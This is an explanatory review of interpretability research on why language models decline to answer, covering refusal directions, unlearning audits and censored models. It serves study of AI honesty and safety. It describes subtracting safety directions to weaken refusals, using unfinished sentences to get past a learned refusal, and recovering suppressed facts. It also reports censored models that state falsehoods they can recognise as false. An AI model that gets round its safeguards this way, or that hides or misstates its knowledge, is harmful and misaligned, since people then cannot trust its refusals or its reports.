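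These results call for caution because the steering was about twice the normal size of the activations, which put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B guessed Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, which is evasive but not a refusal, and is also wrong because the list was of basketball players. The researchers counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, so they would not have counted a blank reply.

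### Steering can also stop the model from fetching the fact

In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads favours the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Ferrando and colleagues located the heads by patching. They copied activations from a prompt with a known name into one with an unknown name and checked which copies changed the prediction.

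These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced attention to that name, and adding the "known" feature to an unknown name increased it. The "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced it significantly more than nine of ten.

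This makes recall failure harder to distinguish from suppression. If a model represents the Boardwalk as unfamiliar, the same feature could make it decline to answer and stop the later heads from retrieving "Oasis". A lens reading at the end of the prompt would then show no trace of the name, even if the fact were stored in the weights. If removing the feature makes the model output "Oasis", we still don't know whether the model had originally retrieved the name and suppressed it or had never retrieved it.

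### Declining as the default

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and traced how the features influenced one another on a single prompt. They then tested these connections by changing features in Claude itself.

Claude had no information about the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this refusal. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation activated the group, so declining appears to be Claude's default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, further activated the "can't answer" group.

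When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball". Strengthening those features on the Batkin prompt made Claude name a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

The default refusal seems to come from chat training. When given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, Claude continued with "Pickleball". An unfinished sentence can therefore get past a learned refusal, but the completion may be a guess.

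Turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, a result that fits less well with the work on Gemma. Perhaps the familiar-name features were still suppressing the refusal, or perhaps the researchers had found only some of the features involved. They also had to use strong interventions, and they say their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit is a well-tested account of a few examples, but it may not explain every "I don't know" from Claude, let alone from other models.

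### An early default or a late correction?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions of each kind. For each question x they computed a margin from the logits at the start of the reply:

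Δ(x) = (highest logit among tokens that begin an answer) − (highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal).

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6 percent of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27 percent of them.

Each part of a model adds its output to the activations, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from all the parts. To find which parts mattered, the researchers gave each attention head and each layer's network of neurons a gate that could turn it down. They trained the gates to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, once with extra pressure to open every gate and once with extra pressure to close every gate. They classed a part as promoting answering if its gate stayed open despite pressure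 to close, and as promoting declining if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. Typically about 5 percent of a model's parts fell into either group.

The parts that promote answering were mostly in earlier layers. When the models correctly declined a question, the contributions favoured answering until about 80 percent of the way through the layers, then turned sharply towards declining. When they wrongly attempted one, this shift was too small or came too late.

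This result may be compatible with the picture from Claude, where declining is the default and recognition turns it off, because the two methods measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues add up each part's direct effect on the logits, so an early feature that acts only by switching on a later one would not show up as early. A default to decline could therefore be set in the first layers and reach the logits in the last ones. The questions also differ. An unanswerable question about familiar things may turn the default off, as Michael Jordan's name does, and the late layers may then correct the mistake.

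The intervention results are harder to fit into the Claude account. Turning off the parts that promote answering switched 31.7 percent of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4 percent the other way, when it should have produced more refusals. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. The definition of the margin may also have contributed, because every token that doesn't begin a refusal counts as the beginning of an answer, including the end-of-sequence token. A damaged model that starts its reply with nonsense or returns a blank would therefore appear to have answered.

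Strengthening the parts involved in declining to answer gave a more expected result. Multiplying their output by up to three cut wrongly attempted answers by about a third, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even with a multiplier of 1,000, the models still attempted some unanswerable questions.

The starting figure of 32 percent matters most for a missing answer, because it means the models were inclined to decline nearly a third of answerable questions. The researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts, and it made this mistake on only 12.7 percent of answerable questions. Its overall accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 69 percent for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on the same number of other parts also got about 69 percent, so the gain didn't come from the extra training alone. The circuit evidently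 contains information about answerability that the model's decision doesn't use. But "answerable" here means only that an answer exists, often in a passage supplied with the question, and the model may not have stored it.

### Do ignorance, ambiguity and safety share a mechanism?

A model may decline to answer because it lacks the fact, because the question is unclear, or because it treats the request as unsafe. If one mechanism made it decline in all three cases, weakening that mechanism would reveal little about which reason applied.

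Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared how Qwen3-4B declines ambiguous questions, unanswerable questions and harmful instructions. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should make the model decline. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, because more than one film has that name. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes unanswerable with an invented title. The third set paired harmful instructions with harmless ones. For each set, they averaged the model's activations separately for the two sides of 64 pairs, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction.

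Adding a direction in the middle layers increased refusals of the matching kind, except for refusals of harmful requests, which the model already declined every time. Subtracting the direction reduced those refusals, and random directions had neither effect. A direction could also affect the other kind of refusal. For example, the model had said that it did not recall an invented film character, but with the safety direction subtracted, it named an actress for the role.

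The directions overlap only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Random directions in this model typically score within 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real. Even a small overlap can matter when the push is large, because a push of 16 along the safety direction also moves the activations by about 3 along the missing-knowledge direction (16 × 0.19), and the researchers saw effects from pushes of about that size.

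Cosine similarity is symmetric, so overlap between the directions can't fully explain the asymmetric effects. Changing the ambiguity direction affected refusals for missing knowledge but not for safety, while changing either of the other two affected all three kinds of refusal.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for what questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises have in common inside a model. In three models, a single direction accounted for 55 to 67 percent of the combined squared length of the three directions found separately, one for each kind of question. This share would be 33 percent if the three directions were unrelated and 100 percent if they were identical. Adding the shared direction made the models decline 88 to 93 percent of ordinary trivia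 questions they had otherwise attempted, although the researchers hadn't used trivia questions to find it.

The wording of a refusal can be misleading. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). The models had attempted it before, but with the direction added, Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 12B called it a trick question. Adding a safety direction at the same strength made Llama say that it couldn't provide the information. So the same question can produce a claim of ignorance or a safety refusal depending on which direction is added, regardless of what the model has stored. Subtracting the shared direction made the models attempt more unanswerable questions and weakened their safety refusals.

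Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched in topic and form. Each set has one prompt that a model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each.

| Source | Models | Similarity of ignorance and safety directions | Prompts |
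|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | Invented names for ignorance, harmful instructions for safety, on different topics |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 to 0.68 | Three kinds of unanswerable question, and a separate set of harmful requests |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with a retrained copy of each | 0.70 to 0.79 | Both kinds of refusal on the same topic and in the same form |

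Some of the difference probably comes from the prompts. One kind of prompt in Son and colleagues' data asks how to find someone's phone number, using an invented person to test ignorance and a real person to test safety. A model might treat the question about the invented person as a privacy problem too, which would make the two directions more alike. The table also gives Son and colleagues' figures for the layer where the directions agreed most, whereas Itai and colleagues used the layers where steering worked best.

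Son and colleagues report that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The direction shared by both kinds of refusal favours words such as "sorry", while the parts specific to ignorance or safety become distinct only in the last layers. They trained classifiers to recognise one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on ignorance refusals, but those trained on ignorance refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals. The researchers infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared part. The lower accuracy could also occur if the classifiers trained on ignorance refusals had a useful direction but a badly placed cut-off.

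The three kinds of refusal therefore seem to share part of a mechanism, though estimates of how much they share depend on the models and prompts. If a model declines the Boardwalk question, weakening a general refusal direction can show that it suppressed an answer, but not whether it had treated the question as unknown, unclear or unsafe.

### A familiar name is not a stored fact

The experiments on Gemma and Claude compared familiar names with unfamiliar ones. Itai and colleagues similarly replaced real names with invented ones to study missing knowledge. But a model can recognise a name without having stored the fact in question, and it may have stored a fact about a name it doesn't recognise. The table shows what the default-refusal account predicts for the Boardwalk question.

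| The club's name | The Oasis fact | Likely reply | After weakening the tendency to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stored | "Oasis" | No change |
| Familiar | Missing | A plausible wrong band | Another guess, or the same one |
| Unfamiliar | Stored | "I don't know" | "Oasis", if the model can fetch it |
| Unfamiliar | Missing | "I don't know" | Some band or other |

If the name is familiar and the fact is stored, the default refusal should be off and the model should answer. If it declines anyway, there is another cause. For example, it might be able to answer where Oasis first played but not which band played its first gig at that venue, or post-training might have trained it to avoid questions of this type.

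Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude recognised a name but lacked the fact it was asked for. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude had apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name. "Boardwalk" could cause a similar mistake, because it is an ordinary word and the name of other places, so it may look familiar to a model that has never come across the club.

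The most important case for explaining a missing answer is when a model has stored a fact but does not recognise the name in the question. Suppose the club where Oasis played their first gig appeared in the training data only in articles about the band. The model might correctly complete "Oasis played their first gig at the" but not recognise the club's name when a question starts with it. It would then decline to answer, with the same "unknown" feature active as in a model that had never stored the fact.

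The labels used to find these features can't separate those two cases either. Ferrando and colleagues labeled a name unknown when the model got every fact about it wrong, but acknowledge that a model can know about something and still fail to recall the requested facts. If a model has stored everything about a player but recalls each fact only half the time, it will miss all three tested facts 12.5 percent of the time. For films, with six facts, the figure is 1.6 percent. Recall failures are common even in large models, so the "unknown" group probably contains some names whose facts the model had stored. Guessing causes the opposite error, for example when a city's name gives away its country.

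The same researchers looked for a signal tied more closely to the particular fact. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they excluded refusals and searched for features whose activation just before the reply differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 and is also active in news reports about unknown causes and undisclosed details. Because it is measured after the whole question, it could in principle detect a case like Karpathy's. But a wrong answer can result from failed recall as well as from missing knowledge, so this feature can't distinguish the two either.

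To tell missing knowledge from suppressed output when names are unfamiliar, a researcher can weaken the refusal on many such questions. The researcher can then check, as with a probe, whether the model names the right bands more often than it does when the clubs are swapped. If it doesn't, its replies are guesses, like the random sports it gave for Michael Batkin.

The layer at which the researcher intervenes could help distinguish suppression from recall failure. Turning off only the late parts that promote declining doesn't change the earlier retrieval of facts, so if this produces "Oasis", the model had already retrieved the name and was suppressing it. If "Oasis" appears only after the researcher makes the club look familiar in the middle layers, before the heads that retrieve facts, the model had more likely failed to recall it.

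## Does training erase knowledge or only stop it from being stated?

With the Boardwalk question, researchers have to work out whether the fact was ever in the weights. There is much less doubt about this for two groups of models. Unlearned models could state certain facts before further training taught them to stop, and their developers usually still have the earlier version. Censored models, which developers trained to avoid certain subjects, sometimes state facts that they otherwise deny. For both groups, researchers can therefore ask whether training removed the knowledge or only keeps it out of the reply.

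### Why the tests need a model that never learned the content

Suppose a developer trains a model on the history of the Boardwalk until it answers "Oasis", then trains it to forget that material. Researchers can check for remaining knowledge by questioning the model, by trying to decode the answer from its activations, or by retraining it on a little of the old material and measuring how quickly it relearns the rest.

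Questioning is the weakest of these tests, because some unlearning methods aim only at the output. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare the logit of each token y in a forgotten text with the logits of the k likeliest alternatives:

m = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over those alternatives. Training lowers this margin and stops once it is small enough at most positions. Let ρ be the largest share of the probability that the forgotten token may keep, counting only itself and the alternatives. If a fraction 1 − α of the T tokens meet that limit, the chance of reproducing the whole text exactly is at most ρ^((1−α)T).

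With ρ at 0.5 and α at 0.2, the bound is about one in a trillion (0.5^40) for a 50-token passage and 50 percent for a one-token answer such as "Oasis". Such a method can therefore stop a model from copying an article while leaving a short fact easy to extract.

Decoding and relearning test for knowledge that doesn't appear in the output, but they require comparison with a reference model, trained in the same way except that it never saw the content. The reference model will sometimes guess "Oasis" too, and it will also learn from new examples. If ten minutes of training raises the unlearned model from 5 to 60 percent correct and the reference from 5 to 55, only the 5-point difference suggests that the unlearned model retained some knowledge. An even cleaner test is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the others, provided that none can be inferred from another.

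For facts learned in pre-training, a reference model that never saw them has to be trained from scratch, which almost nobody can afford to do for a large model. The TOFU benchmark avoids this by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then train it to forget some of them. The reference is a copy of the original model fine-tuned only on the rest.

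*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 13 metrics using models that handle both images and text and whose exposure to the content is known. It checks whether each metric can distinguish models that had seen the content from models that had not, and whether the metric's result holds up after relearning or compression. A statistical comparison of distributions distinguished the models best but did less well on the second check. BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, performed best overall.

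### Decoding the forgotten text from each layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests whether models still carry content in their activations after unlearning it. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the TOFU benchmark, Llama 2 7B on news articles from the MUSE benchmark, and Zephyr 7B on questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark.

Each layer was given its own decoder, a new output matrix trained to turn that layer's activations into text. The decoder started as a copy of the model's own output matrix. It was trained on 80 percent of the forgotten questions and answers, then tested on writing answers to the other 20 percent. It has to produce an answer, whereas an ordinary probe only rates one it is given.

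On all three benchmarks, the decoders recovered content that the models no longer output. One MUSE question asks in which year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005, for all three.

The decoder might have picked up the model's guess rather than hidden knowledge. John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and a stag party normally comes shortly before the ceremony, so a model that had never seen the article could have worked out the year.

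The decoder might also supply content it learned during its own training. For the small Llama model, an output matrix has about 260 million weights, and the researchers trained it on only 320 question-answer pairs. The forgotten part of TOFU covers 20 authors with 20 questions each, so a random split would put about 16 answers per author into the training data. If several of those answers mention that an author writes poetry, the decoder can learn to link the author's name with poetry and use that link to answer a held-out question about genre. It could do this even if the model knew nothing about the author, because the activations would still carry the name from the question.

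Training the same decoders on a reference model that was never taught the facts would measure both effects, since the decoders would have the same chances to guess and to learn. The study reports no such reference, but it does include a partial control, an unlearning method called PARS that trains the model to defeat such decoders. For the stag party question, the decoder's answer for the PARS model was "2 Silicon Valley techies". So the decoder doesn't always supply the year, though an answer that isn't a year suggests that PARS may have scrambled the activations more generally.

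In the biology results, how the methods ranked depended on the test. RMU, a method that pushes a middle layer's activations on forgotten topics toward a random direction, scored 31.2 percent on the multiple-choice version, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Two other methods, NPO and SimNPO, scored about 42 percent. But when the decoders had to write free text, they recovered more from RMU than from the other two. Disrupting the choice between four lettered answers is evidently easier than removing the underlying knowledge.

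The logit lens can miss information that the output matrix hardly responds to, and the study's proof shows how much can stay hidden in this way. Suppose the forgotten answer S shifts the final activations along one direction by μ(S), with random noise of variance τ² on top. Let ε be the most that one unit of movement in that direction can change any logit, after subtracting changes common to all of them, which softmax cancels. Then

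information about S in the activations ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information about S in the next token ≤ ε² × Var(μ(S)),

where N, the entropy power, measures how widely μ(S) is spread. The second bound falls to zero with ε, while the first doesn't depend on ε at all. (The first bound is empty if S has only a finite list of possible values, because N is then zero, but the general point survives.)

The proof concerns the last step, from the final activations to the logits. In the stag party example, the answer was readable at layer 28 but missing from the output three layers later. The layers in between may have removed it, in which case an unresponsive output matrix doesn't explain its absence.

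### What relearning recovered

The same researchers then briefly trained each unlearned model on part of the forgotten news. The table scores each model out of 100 on how closely it continues an article word for word and on how many of the key words in a correct answer it produces. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO are different ways of training against the forgotten text, and SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

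| Model | Copying, before | Copying, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not unlearned | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

The models unlearned with NPO and SAM had almost entirely stopped copying the text, and a little further training brought back most of the original score. But the models unlearned with SimNPO and GradDiff ended up scoring well above the model that had not undergone unlearning. Unlearning can't leave a model with more knowledge than it started with, so the further training must have taught the models some of this text. The test covers the whole forgotten set, including the part used in that further training. Without the reference, we can't tell how much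 of NPO's rise from 0.3 to 41.5 is recovery and how much is new learning.

Unlearning was also incomplete from the start. Every method left the model with more than 60 percent of its original score on the questions, although some of that score may come from guessing.

PARS resisted relearning best on the news articles. After relearning, its copying score was about a third lower than SAM's and its question score about a tenth lower. The paper's summary puts these reductions at 61 and 19 percent, but its results table doesn't support those figures. On TOFU, PARS started lower than NPO, at 13.0 against 18.6, but both scored 20.4 after relearning. If PARS had erased more of the content, its score should have stayed below NPO's.

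The researchers sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question and estimated how often at least one in a set of 64 would be correct. The original model scored 84.3, PARS 73.7 and RMU 96.7. The RMU model can't contain more information about the authors than the model it was made from. Its answers may have been more varied, which would make a correct one more likely by chance. A model never trained on the authors might also score high with 64 attempts, and then even PARS's 73.7 would be weak evidence of retained knowledge.

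### Unlearned and residual knowledge

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compare a model's activations before unlearning, B, with those after it, U. They measure, in bits, how much each reveals about a label Y, which records whether a text belonged to the forgotten set. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

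Some information about Y appears only in B, some only in U, and some in both:

information in B = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

information in U = residual knowledge + information only in U.

Unlearned knowledge is thus what the original model's activations revealed and the new model's don't. Residual knowledge is what both reveal. (A fourth part, which needs B and U together, plays no role in the audit.)

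To estimate the residual part, the researchers train one linear classifier on each model's final-layer activations and require the two to make the same predictions. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(Y|B) and H(Y|U) are the uncertainty that each classifier leaves, then

residual = H(Y) − ½ [H(Y|B) + H(Y|U)],

for the best pair of classifiers that agree.

In one example from TOFU, a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's most popular book, the classifier on the original model gave a 95 percent probability that the text was in the forgotten set. The one on the unlearned model gave 17 percent, so the trace was mostly gone. In another, a question about Xin Lee Williams's writing style, the figures were 92 and 85 percent, so the trace was still there.

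The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality is an output test that measures how closely a model behaves like one that never saw the forgotten authors. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
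| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Reference, never taught | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The reference row is a control for the others. If the classifiers could recognise forgotten texts from their wording alone, they would also do so in the reference model. They found almost nothing there, so the 0.41 bits after gradient ascent seem to come from training. Results for Gemma and Qwen models were much the same.

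But the numbers aren't quite consistent. By definition, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to the information in the original model, which is the same for every method, so the sums should be equal. Instead, they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The errors may therefore reach a quarter of a bit, which is more than the difference in residual knowledge between any two neighbouring methods. The contrast between gradient ascent and RMU is probably real, but the order of the methods in the middle could easily be wrong.

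It is also unclear what the classifier could learn about the label from the original model's activations, because that model had trained on every author in the same way and the choice of which to forget came later. The classifier may just have learned to recognise individual authors, but then it should have done so in the reference model too.

A more basic limit is that the label records only whether a text was in the forgotten set, not what the text said. A model may keep a trace of having seen "Xin Lee Williams" after losing every fact about the author. This limit is probably one reason RMU has the least residual knowledge in the audit but leaked so much in the decoder study. The two studies also used different models, and the audit applied its classifiers only to the final layer, while RMU interferes with a middle one.

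The residual score partly predicts how well forgotten content can be recovered. Across models and methods, it correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with how well further training restored the content, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text. For another recovery method, which weakens the model's tendency to decline to answer, the score's correlations were 0.45 to 0.56.

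Goel and colleagues then used the classifiers to make the model decline any question that still showed a strong trace. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 without removing any knowledge from the weights. The score rose because the system had become better at suppressing answers, which an output test can't distinguish from forgetting.

### Does missing knowledge look scattered?

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs no training at all. They take questions with their answers and replace the names, so that Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. For each text they subtract the activations of the renamed version from those of the original:

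Δ = h(original) − h(renamed).

The subtraction should remove the effect of grammar and leave what the name itself contributes. These differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. To measure the scatter, the researchers divide the differences into ten groups and average each group. They scale the averages to length one and take the mean squared distance between them. The result is 0 if all the averages point the same way and 2 if they are unrelated.

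Researchers compared 96 texts about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. In Llama 3 8B, the scatter was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors. In Qwen2.5 14B, the two values were nearly equal, at 1.12 and 1.15.

A related measure, based on squared cosines, gave the paper's most striking number, an effect size of 21.5 (the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread). For that figure, the researchers chose the layer where the two subjects differed most. At a single layer common to all the models, two Qwen models showed the reverse order, with more scatter for Harry Potter. Later analyses of nine models put the effect at 0.92 and 0.49. A fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model also separated the subjects, with an effect of 1.65, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the whole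 effect.

More seriously, the two subjects differ in more than familiarity. All the Harry Potter texts come from one story, so the same few names are repeatedly changed into the same substitutes, and the differences will tend to be similar. A random 100 of TOFU's 4,000 questions cover about 80 different authors, each with a different substitute. Even a model not trained on anything about Harry Potter might therefore show less scatter for it than for TOFU. Results with *Star Wars* were similar, but that is also a single story. A fair control would be an invented series of novels with recurring characters.

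This matters less for the paper's unlearning experiments, which apply five methods to the same three subjects. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers, yet the scatter hardly differed from the original model's, as we would expect if training had suppressed the answers rather than erased the knowledge.

The researchers then checked whether scatter predicts how much each recovery test brings back. When the model was given related questions with answers, more scatter went with less recovery (a correlation of −0.51 over about 45 runs). In the tests that used an optimised prompt or shifted the model's activations, related measures of spread correlated positively with recovery, at 0.45 and 0.48. None of the measures predicted the results of a fourth test, which uses the model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data.

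So the same amount of scatter can mean a fact is harder or easier to recover, depending on who is trying and how. Peleg and colleagues suggest that recovery by example needs one coherent direction, while the other methods can use many, but they haven't tested this. Only the link with recovery by example was significant and remained stable when they left out single runs, and that method recovered almost nothing on average. For now, low scatter after unlearning is a reason to suspect suppression, but high scatter isn't good evidence of erasure.

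### Can unlearning go deeper?

Some methods try to change what the layers store. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first locate the layers whose neurons contribute most to recalling a fact. They then train those layers to move the activations for the material to be forgotten away from their original positions, and filter out changes that would damage other knowledge. They report near-complete removal on the MUSE and WMDP benchmarks, with losses of 3.1 and 1.7 percent in general ability.

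Moving activations is not the same as erasing what they distinguish. Suppose training moves every forgotten fact part of the way toward one random point u, so that

h_new = (1 − λ) h + λ u.

Suppose training moves every activation a fraction λ of the way toward one fixed vector. The difference between the activations for any two facts is then multiplied by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.9, a tenth of the difference remains, and a newly trained decoder can scale it back up by ten. The facts become unrecoverable only if λ reaches 1 or noise obscures the remaining difference. This may be why RMU, which changes activations in roughly this way, could appear to remove knowledge on multiple-choice tests while a decoder could still recover it.

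Compression offers another check on how deep the change goes. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, and rounding can undo small changes. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.32 to 0.34 becomes 0.3, just as it would have without unlearning. Larger changes in a few chosen layers should survive rounding better than tiny changes everywhere. But survival would show only that the change is durable, since a large change can block a fact as well as delete it. Decoding and relearning tests would therefore still need a reference for comparison.

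### Models trained to avoid a subject

Unlearning experiments mostly use facts that researchers recently added to the model. Censored models are closer to ordinary practice because developers trained them for release. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often deny or avoid facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. It mainly uses Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

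The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 for tuning and 90 for testing. To build an answer key, they asked GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept facts that appeared in at least three replies, and had another model check them. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

Qwen3-32B stated 45 percent of the relevant facts per reply on average, and the smaller model stated 14 percent. About 37 percent of Qwen3-32B's replies and 45 percent of the smaller model's contained at least one false statement. Outright refusals were rarer, at 6 and 18 percent respectively, partly because the questions were selected for low accuracy. The accuracy score gave a refusal 50 points and a falsehood close to zero, so the selected questions were mainly ones that produced falsehoods.

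There are two reasons to think that the models know the facts. They occasionally reply truthfully, and the researchers could get more true statements from them by changing the prompt or briefly training them further, without using information about the censored subjects. The table pools ten replies to each question. A fact counts as stated if more replies state it than contradict it, and as contradicted if the reverse is true.

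| Model | Stated, normal use | Contradicted, normal use | Stated, best recovery method | Contradicted, best recovery method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 22% | 86% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27% | 44% | 73% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 25% | 92% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 31% | 92% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 32% | 81% | 7% |

A model that merely wrote more would state more of the facts by chance, but it would also contradict more of them, and here contradictions fell in every model. Some of the facts are also hard to guess, such as the link between the Chinese manifesto Charter 08 and Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. Others are easy to guess. A question about a 2019 incident, for example, might itself suggest that year's protests against Hong Kong's extradition bill.

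Recall failure is another possible explanation, because a changed prompt can help a model recall as well as get past a learned habit. Reasoning, which recovered many facts that ordinary models had stored but couldn't recall, made little difference in Qwen3-32B. The share of facts in an average reply went from 45 to 48 percent, and the share of replies with falsehoods stayed at 37. This fits suppression better, although the same training may have shaped the reasoning too. (The smaller model reasons even with the setting off, so it can't provide this comparison.)

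The most useful missing control is a copy of each model from just before the censorship training. If that copy produced the facts freely, there would be little doubt that later training suppressed them. With every method, some facts were missing from all ten replies, though not necessarily the same ones. If no method brought out a fact, the model may lack that knowledge.

Knowledge can be recovered without pushing the model toward honesty. Unrelated chat in the prompt helped, and so did further training on ordinary instructions. Much of the effect may come from disrupting a narrow behavior that post-training had tied to one kind of conversation. But not every disruption works, since training on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek made the replies less honest.

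The models were also good at spotting their own falsehoods. The researchers showed each model one of its replies as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. They left out borderline replies. They then averaged each model's accuracy on truthful replies and its accuracy on untruthful ones, so that guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
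|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the reply | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges it as another model's reply | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model judges it as its own reply | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A linear probe on the activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of its untruthful replies and only 8 percent of its truthful ones. It must therefore have some information that contradicts what it wrote, though it may partly be detecting the tone of an official statement. In the third row, the smaller model was asked directly about its last reply and reported errors more often after truthful replies than after false ones. If training can distort a model's account of its own answers, an "I don't know" from the same model is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

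The probe learned from pairs in which the model made the same true statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. None of the pairs concerned censored subjects, so the result suggests that the models represent something like falsehood in general. But the probe did poorly on simpler tests. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC for telling true answers from false ones was 0.61 in the larger model and 0.53 in the smaller. On the ten censored questions used for tuning, it was about 0.55 in both. Since the probe barely separates true from false on ordinary questions, it may be detecting a style of evasion in the censored replies. Casademunt and colleagues also got better results from Qwen3-32B by just asking it.

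## How much can be inferred from text alone?

The researchers who studied unlearned and censored models could inspect the weights, but most people who get a blank reply can only send more prompts and read the responses.

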